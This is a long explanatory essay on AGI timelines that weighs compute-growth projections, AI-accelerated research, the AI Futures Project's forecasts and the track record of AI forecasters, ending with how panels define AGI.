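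AI could affect the forecasts for 2032 without causing an explosion. Suppose growth in training compute falls from 4x to 2x a year. To keep effective compute growing 12x a year, algorithms would have to improve 6x a year instead of 3x, which is about 1.6 times as fast. By Cotra's square-root formula, that takes about 2.7 times as much research labour at first. If AI gives Anthropic's researchers something like a tenfold boost, it could more than make up for a slowdown of that size, but a 1.6x boost could not. The labour requirement would also rise every year as ideas became harder to find and compute for experiments grew more slowly. The AI researchers would themselves need chips to run. AI labour could therefore delay a slowdown without preventing it.

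### From a faster pace to a date

Three months before its November update, the AI Futures Project published forecasts from a model that simulates how automation changes the pace of research. Even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7x by November 2026. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%.

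After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues tried several quicker methods alongside the full model:

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, rising in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
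| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop driven by software alone | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

There are two dates for research taste because one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters and the other doesn't. For uplift per ECI point, the later date comes from taking the staff estimates at face value. The earlier one comes from assuming that AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and that the whole speed-up has come since.

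The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them use data from one company, Anthropic, and two use its employees' estimates of their own productivity. Davidson's model reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, which is the point in dispute. The extrapolations of staff estimates and automation levels could instead underestimate progress, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

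The filtered model has a different weakness. The group took the existing model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in them. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Yet models still showed poor research judgement in METR's and Epoch's tests that autumn, so some caution about the February 2027 date is reasonable. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

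Filtering also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7x. Suppose too that METR would report such a result 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance after reading the report is

(0.04 × 0.7) ÷ (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23%

Someone who doubted the model and started at 20% would end at 64%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that the report can justify a large change of mind without making the 1.7x figure certain.

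The group's members went further, and all of them now expect SAR to arrive during 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) by the end of that year range from 35% to 65%. For TED-AI to exist by then, SAR would have to arrive early enough and fix the remaining weaknesses quickly enough.

Other people who follow the field have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In May, before the assessment, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

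In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel thought AI would struggle to do significant jobs without continual learning, but he has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason he gives is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research.

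This is true of making a training run cheaper or a kernel faster, where a program can measure the gain. Choosing a research direction is closer to the messy work that models still do badly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects the routine work to be automated first and points out that most progress between breakthroughs like the transformer is incremental, but says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good research judgement. SAR requires that judgement, because a company would have to prefer AI alone to the best human researchers. Research could still speed up a lot more without it, so progress could run well ahead of the old trend in 2028 even if SAR arrives years late.

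The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group itself is calling for a pause, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At the time, Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before.

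## When would growth slow, and what would that do to the chance of AGI?

Todd's last premise is that if AGI has not arrived by the time growth in chips and researchers slows, it will be less likely to arrive in any later year. The reasoning is that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so each tenfold increase has some chance of being enough. When effective compute grows 12x a year, developers get slightly more than one tenfold increase every year. At 2x a year, they would get one about every three years, and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it had not arrived before, would fall accordingly.

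### How sharply could growth slow?

The clearest calculation comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, the 2025 essay that also estimated how much text sparse models need:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could do 7.2 × 10^18 calculations a second. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to do 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026. That is roughly 160 times as many, or growth of 3.55x a year.
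2. At that rate, the largest training system grows 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028 (3.55^6).
3. Better chips contribute only about 1.4x a year, and bigger budgets have to supply the rest. The largest system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, an increase of about 2.35x a year.
4. If costs keep rising at that rate, the largest system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 price borderline plausible and the 2030 price probably out of reach, unless AI had become much more capable by then.
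5. When budgets stop growing, only the 1.4x from better chips remains. Another 2,000-fold increase then takes ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 22 years, which is around 2050.

One commenter thought this too pessimistic and based an estimate on chip production instead of budgets. If production grows 1.3x a year and chips improve 1.2x a year, computing power grows 1.56x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming that budgets grow slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Similar budget growth after 2028 would increase computing power by about 1.1x a year, on top of the 1.4x from better chips. Both expected the second increase to be complete by about 2045, but Nesov expected a painful early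 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base, rather than steady growth throughout.

Another commenter thought the estimate might be too optimistic. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if sales level off, chips may improve more slowly. At 1.2x a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take more than 40 years.

The change would also be more gradual than a drop from 3.55x to 1.4x, because companies keep their old chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.5x a year when spending levels off, and chips keep improving 1.4x a year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third.

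Todd says that if growth slowed to 50% a year, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. His figure is right if effective compute as a whole grows 50% a year, because 14 years of that growth multiplies it by about 290 (1.5^14). But he describes compute and algorithms as each growing 50% a year, which would multiply effective compute by 2.25 a year (1.5 × 1.5), and the same step would take about seven years.

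Seven years is the better estimate. Nesov and his commenter settled on compute growth of about 1.55x a year. If research effort also kept growing 1.55x a year, algorithms would improve about 1.5x a year by Tadepalli's formula. Progress would still be about a third as fast as at 12x a year.

### When would anyone notice?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Nesov that progress lags behind growth in compute. Companies need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, Greenblatt would not expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace even if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

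Others expect a shorter delay. In Whitfill and colleagues' model for forecasting time horizons, algorithmic progress takes months to make half its adjustment to a change in compute growth. In Tadepalli's formula, algorithmic progress halves in the second year after research effort stops growing. Neither calculation includes the time new methods take to reach a released model, so a delay of about two years seems reasonable. A slowdown in compute growth that began in 2029 would therefore have little effect for most of the period to 2032.

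### How does the estimate look after 2026?

Nesov's figure for 2026 was accurate, although SpaceX reached it with Colossus 2, rather than OpenAI in Abilene.

The 2028 figure looks too high for a single site. It requires about 15 million H100-equivalents, four times as many as Meta's Hyperion should have at the start of that year. Nesov has since lowered his expectations in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, where he expects 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028 instead of the 5 gigawatts the trend would require. He thinks compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031 and then grow barely faster than chips get cheaper.

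Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest pretraining run will use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which is growth of about 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year afterwards. A shortage of text makes the later increase less valuable, since the 2031 model would have only a fifteenth of the data it could use. Nesov estimates that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 will be about two-thirds as large as the one from 2026 to 2028. It would also take three years instead of two, so pretraining would advance at less than half its earlier pace.

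Money, however, has been easier to find than Nesov assumed. If OpenAI triples its $50 billion compute budget again in 2027, to about $150 billion, a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks extravagant. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027.

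Higher equipment prices account for part of that increase, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), so computing power will grow less than the budgets suggest. Growth of 60% a year also cannot continue for long, because it would bring the nine companies' spending to about $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, so $6 trillion would be more than 5%. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, spending growth will have to slow at about the time Nesov predicted.

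### What would a slowdown do to the probabilities?

The following numbers are invented, to show how the argument works. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 12% from 2027 to 2029 and 4% afterwards. The chance that it has arrived by the end of 2032 is then

1 − 0.88³ × 0.96³ ≈ 40%

The drop from 12% to 4% matches the earlier estimate that progress would be about a third as fast. Other assumptions give:

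| Yearly chance of AGI (invented) | By 2028 | By 2032 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 2029, then 4% | 23% | 40% | 57% |
| 12% to 2031, then 4% | 23% | 49% | 63% |
| 12% to 2029, then 8% | 23% | 47% | 73% |
| 12% throughout | 23% | 54% | 83% |

A slowdown after 2029 would not change the chance of AGI by 2028. It would lower the chance by 2032 by 14 percentage points if progress slows at once, but by only about five if progress slows after a two-year delay. The largest effect is on the years after 2032. In the first row, the eight years from 2033 to 2040 add 17 points, less than 2027 and 2028 combined.

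The yearly chance of AGI might rise before it falls. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt gave a 15% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033, which implies a yearly chance of about 5% up to 2029 and about 10% over the next four years. Models in 2025 were clearly too weak to automate research soon, so full automation was unlikely in the first few years. Greenblatt was forecasting a narrower milestone than AGI, and he did so before the advances of 2026. His forecast is consistent with a peak between 2029 and 2032, but it doesn't cover the later years in which Todd expects the decline.

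### Does AGI depend on growth?

The falling yearly chance of AGI follows only if AGI requires more of what developers are already scaling up, but it might instead require a new idea. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) treats companies' efforts to collect expert demonstrations as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning" that AGI must have. It compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into code. Robotics is the clearest example, because people can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little practice, so the main problem is not poor hardware or too little data.

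If a missing idea could come to someone at any time, slower growth in compute would not make it less likely. The number of researchers and experiments might matter more than how fast either is growing, and both would be far larger in 2033 than in 2026 even if growth had stopped by then. The third row of the table is a compromise in which half of the yearly chance depends on growth.

The history of the field supports something like this compromise, because the transformer and reasoning training were both new ideas that reached their full benefit only with a lot of compute. Such ideas would become rarer if compute stopped growing, because researchers would use up those that work with the compute they had. A discovery that needed no extra compute could come in 2029 or 2045, and Todd's argument gives no reason to favour the earlier date.

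Revenue could also postpone the slowdown. Nesov's estimate assumes that reinforcement learning stops producing gains and that AI has no transformative commercial success, and he said he did not particularly expect that outcome. A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, far below Microsoft's $250 billion. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was already running at $65 billion a year.

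Revenue would have to rise much further to pay for the $770 billion system. If a company spread that cost over two years and spent as much each year on serving customers, its compute bill would be $770 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, it would reach about $1 trillion in 2030, more than enough to cover that bill. Nesov estimates that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year, so revenue on this scale would have to come from work that people now do for wages.

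Even a company with enough money to keep scaling would need enough chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said the shortage was of chips, not power. Wiblin adds that the number of machines that print chips is growing by only 20% a year. AI has grown faster than that by taking production away from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers, and by 2030 it will use a huge share of all chips and memory. With 1.2x as many machines and chips that are 1.2x to 1.35x better each year, computing power would grow about 1.4x to 1.6x a year, close to the rate that Nesov and his commenter agreed on. Revenue can therefore delay the slowdown by perhaps a year or two, but companies would have to order new factories years in advance to prevent it.

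Automated research is the remaining way to keep the yearly chance of AGI high. Wiblin says that if a company replaced its whole research staff with AI, progress might only double, or it might speed up ten- or twentyfold. Suppose compute and algorithms have both slowed to 1.5x a year. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise it to 2.25x a year. Effective compute would then grow about 3.4x a year, which is roughly half the old pace of 12x in powers of ten. To return to 12x, algorithms would have to improve about five times as fast as they did after the slowdown.

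### What could end the trend early?

A war over Taiwan would do the most direct damage to the supply of chips. Early in 2025, Todd cited a Metaculus forecast that gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030. He expected an invasion to destroy most of the factories there, and thought a huge effort elsewhere could restore some supply within a couple of years. That may be optimistic, since Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build. If a war happened in 2028, new factories might produce little before 2032.

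Training would continue on the chips already installed, and the leading developers could expand for a while by outbidding others for those chips. Governments might also spend heavily on AI for military reasons. Epoch AI suggests that an "AI Manhattan Project" could speed up construction, though it could not quickly replace Taiwan's factories.

A financial reversal would work more slowly. *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* ("Hyperscalers race to build AI infrastructure, with 2026 capital spending expected to pass $600 billion", 2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, compares the AI boom with the telecoms bubble of the late 1990s. The essential difference it finds is that telecoms companies relied on debt, while technology companies are paying with their own cash.

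Capital spending is outgrowing the cloud companies' cash flow. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that a London research firm projects a $600 billion gap. Further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can decide to stop funding it in much less time than it takes to build a data centre.

A crash around 2030, when growth would already be slowing, would cause a longer delay than one in 2027. If a crash left the largest training system at a third of its planned size, companies would need less than a year to catch up with growth of 3.55x a year, but more than three years at 1.4x.

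Governments or companies might also slow AI down on purpose. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if evidence shows one is needed. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, calling for an international effort to develop technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. Wiblin declined in 2023 to sign a well-known call for a pause, but now thinks the benefits of slowing down will soon outweigh the costs.

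None of this commits anyone to stop. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development ("Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", Reason, November 2026). The bill has not become law.

A temporary pause on large training runs would mainly delay AGI. Companies would keep installing hardware unless the pause also covered chip production. If their total computing power kept growing 2.5x a year, they would have about six times as much after two years and could use it as soon as the pause ended.

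Even a fairly likely shock changes the overall probabilities only modestly. If the first row of the table included a 25% risk of a shock at the start of 2028 that immediately cut the yearly chance of AGI to 4%, the chance of AGI by 2028 would fall from 23% to 21%, and the chance by 2032 from 40% to 37%.

This calculation treats the shock as unrelated to AI progress, which is roughly fair for a war over Taiwan. But investors are most likely to withdraw if AI disappoints, and AGI by 2032 would already be improbable in that case. Allowing for a crash should therefore lower the estimate even less than calculated. A deliberate slowdown could lower it more, because governments are most likely to act when AGI looks close. If they stopped half of the projects that would otherwise have reached AGI by 2028, the chance of AGI by that date would fall from 23% to about 11%.

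## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Any estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in a given year has to rely on judgement. Enough predictions about AI have come due since early 2025 to check how good forecasters' judgement has been.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Many of them come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects numerical predictions about AI. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its AI experts with the public and with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

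| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | Lower than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
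| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

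Todd is assessing a debate in which he has taken a side. His 2025 case for AGI by 2030 looks cautious if nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, and he chose which questions to discuss. However, the results are public, and he reports that his revenue forecast may prove too high. He blames his misses mainly on assuming that progress would fall somewhere between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as hard as going from 10% to 20%.

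Forecasts were more accurate on a different set of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who predicted several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points and overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by seven.

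FrontierMath results show that an accurate forecast for one year doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the next. OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% around the time of the survey, so the odds of solving a problem roughly doubled during 2025. Another doubling would have given a score of about 60% at the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September of that year. LEAP's experts had been even more cautious, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), giving models a 50% chance of reaching 55% by 2027 and the same chance of reaching 75% by 2030.

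### Mathematics: a 30-year forecast

Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved math problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median answer was about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports a similar median from the 2023 round of 27 years, or about 2050.

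In September 2026, OpenAI seems to have used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the predicted 30-year wait lasted 21 months. Solutions to hundreds of other open problems followed in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens calls one of them a result he "thought was complete science fiction". By early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* listed a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude.

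People who followed AI more closely did better, though not by much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

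The surveyed researchers were far too pessimistic on this question, even though critics often worry that expert surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### Grading *AI 2027*

One well-known forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In the project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) express each result as a pace, where 1x means that a measure is moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5x means half as fast.

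The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Compare the actual change in a measure with the change in the scenario. The scenario has SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, for example, but the best model reached 74.5%. That is 2.5 points out of 13, or 19% of the predicted rise.
2. Average the results within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then across categories. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate the total.
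3. Divide the time between publication and a milestone in the scenario by the overall pace. The scenario reaches full coding automation after 21 months, so at a pace of 0.65 it would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months.

In February 2026, the overall pace was about 65%. A preliminary count in July raised it to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. If the pace stayed constant, the scenario's milestones would arrive on these dates:

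| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The pace probably won't stay constant. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the dates for the 65% row moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

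The overall figure also depends on the graders' choices. In February, averaging the individual predictions without grouping them would have given 75% instead of 65%. In August, the graders dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore comes partly from a change in what they counted.

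The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as the group's model implied, but only two-thirds as fast as a curve the group had published by mistake. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The least accurate prediction was that public concern about AI would rise; the survey the group used showed no increase.

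The grade for AI's help with research was also very low. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research, so the figure is an educated guess. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, after METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. But Lifland and colleagues later interpreted METR's November assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

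*AI 2027*, the most aggressive detailed scenario, predicted faster progress than occurred, while Todd's panel, like nearly all ordinary forecasts, predicted slower progress over the same period. On most measures, actual progress was closer to *AI 2027*.

### How the scenario's authors changed their minds

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had delayed its prediction of AGI in 2027. It had never confidently made one. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, articles confused the single most likely year with the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Both did move later over the following months, and then moved back:

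| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AGI here means the group's TED-AI milestone. In 2025, Lifland moved his AGI forecast later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing METR's result on developers. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

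AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the reversal. METR's revised tasks and the newest models pointed to faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone demands and could not have been derived from a trend line. By August, his median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, about two years earlier than in January. The whole group shortened its forecasts again in November.

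Other forecasters revised their timelines in the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individual people instead of averages, notes that the group's forecasts moved later in 2025 and sooner in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged very short timelines less likely after GPT-5. He later expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, then changed his mind and expected it to be a good deal faster, as he explains in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

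These reversals show how unstable the estimates are, but they don't discredit the forecasters, who were responding to new evidence and said so. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years over nine months, then earlier by about a year and a half over the next three months. Anyone using a median from late 2026 to choose between 2028 and 2032 should expect it to move by a similar amount again.

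### Predictions that came too early

Bold public claims have a worse record than the panels. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen well-known predictions, and by August 2026 only one of the five that had fallen due had come true: AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.
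- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five widely publicized claims are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the verdicts depend on how each claim is tested. In the ledger, the test of Hinton's claim is whether radiologists lost their jobs. Their number in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That shows his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but it doesn't show how well software reads scans. Amodei's figure has since come true at his own company, where Claude writes over 90% of the code, but it didn't come true across the industry by his deadline. Todd's rule of thumb allows for this kind of delay. Musk's claim is still false a year after its deadline.

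Forecasters have generally been less likely to underestimate AI's wider effects than its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, academic publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

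Revenue is the main exception. Epoch AI's group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group already expected rapid progress, yet its forecast was too low by almost half. Companies were evidently willing to pay for AI well before it visibly affected the whole economy.

According to Nardo (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. Nardo finds that its predictions about politics and culture were mostly wrong. The chance of AGI by 2032 depends partly on politics and culture, because governments and investors can slow the scaling trend.

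### How much does this record tell us about AGI?

Forecasters have clearly underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can score. These are also the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, so the record mainly covers the abilities where fast progress was most likely. Most of the underestimates also come from the same mistake of doubting that the faster trend of 2024 would last. A dozen of them are therefore much weaker evidence than a dozen independent underestimates would be.

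In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do the rest of human work.

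Forecasts of AGI itself are hard to score fairly. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be proven wrong, such as Hans Moravec's prediction of 2010. A forecast of 2060 could be far off, but nobody can tell yet.

Sometimes a forecast's inputs can be checked instead. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which reached a median of 2050, was roughly right about spending and the price of computing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten post quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, explains why the forecast was too slow. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about image recognition, when the true rate was about 200%. Over six years, the difference between 1.3x and 3x a year compounds to a factor of about 150. Correcting that input is a good reason to move her date much earlier, but it does not show whether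 her estimate of the compute that AGI needs was right.

The more closely someone thinks test scores track general ability, the more this record should change their forecast. Suppose someone starts with a 40% chance of AGI by 2032 and thinks the surprising results of 2026 were twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Their estimate should rise to 57%. Someone who starts at 40% but believes that models will keep struggling with messy tasks might think the results were only 1.2 times as likely, and their estimate should rise to 44%.

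## What probabilities do forecasters give for 2028 and 2032?

Published estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 range from under 0.1% to 65% or more, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. Few give a percentage for 2028 or 2032. Most give only a median year, so readers have to estimate the chance for other years themselves.

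### What the panels and surveys asked

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. A system on sale must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after a company builds one.

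The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039. If that chance builds up evenly from the date of the survey, it reaches about 4% by the end of 2028 and 10% by the end of 2032. The 4% is probably too high, because someone who expects AGI around 2050 would probably put a lower chance on each of the next two years than on each year of the late 2030s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

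Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them later. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026, its roughly 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. Metaculus settles both questions with fixed tests. For the earlier milestone, a single system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
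- answer questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers
- explore every room of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, within 100 hours of play

The later milestone requires AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a model car from the kit's instructions. Neither question tests whether AI can do a job. The easier question could also stay open long after a system could pass, because developers have little reason to train a model on so few exam papers.

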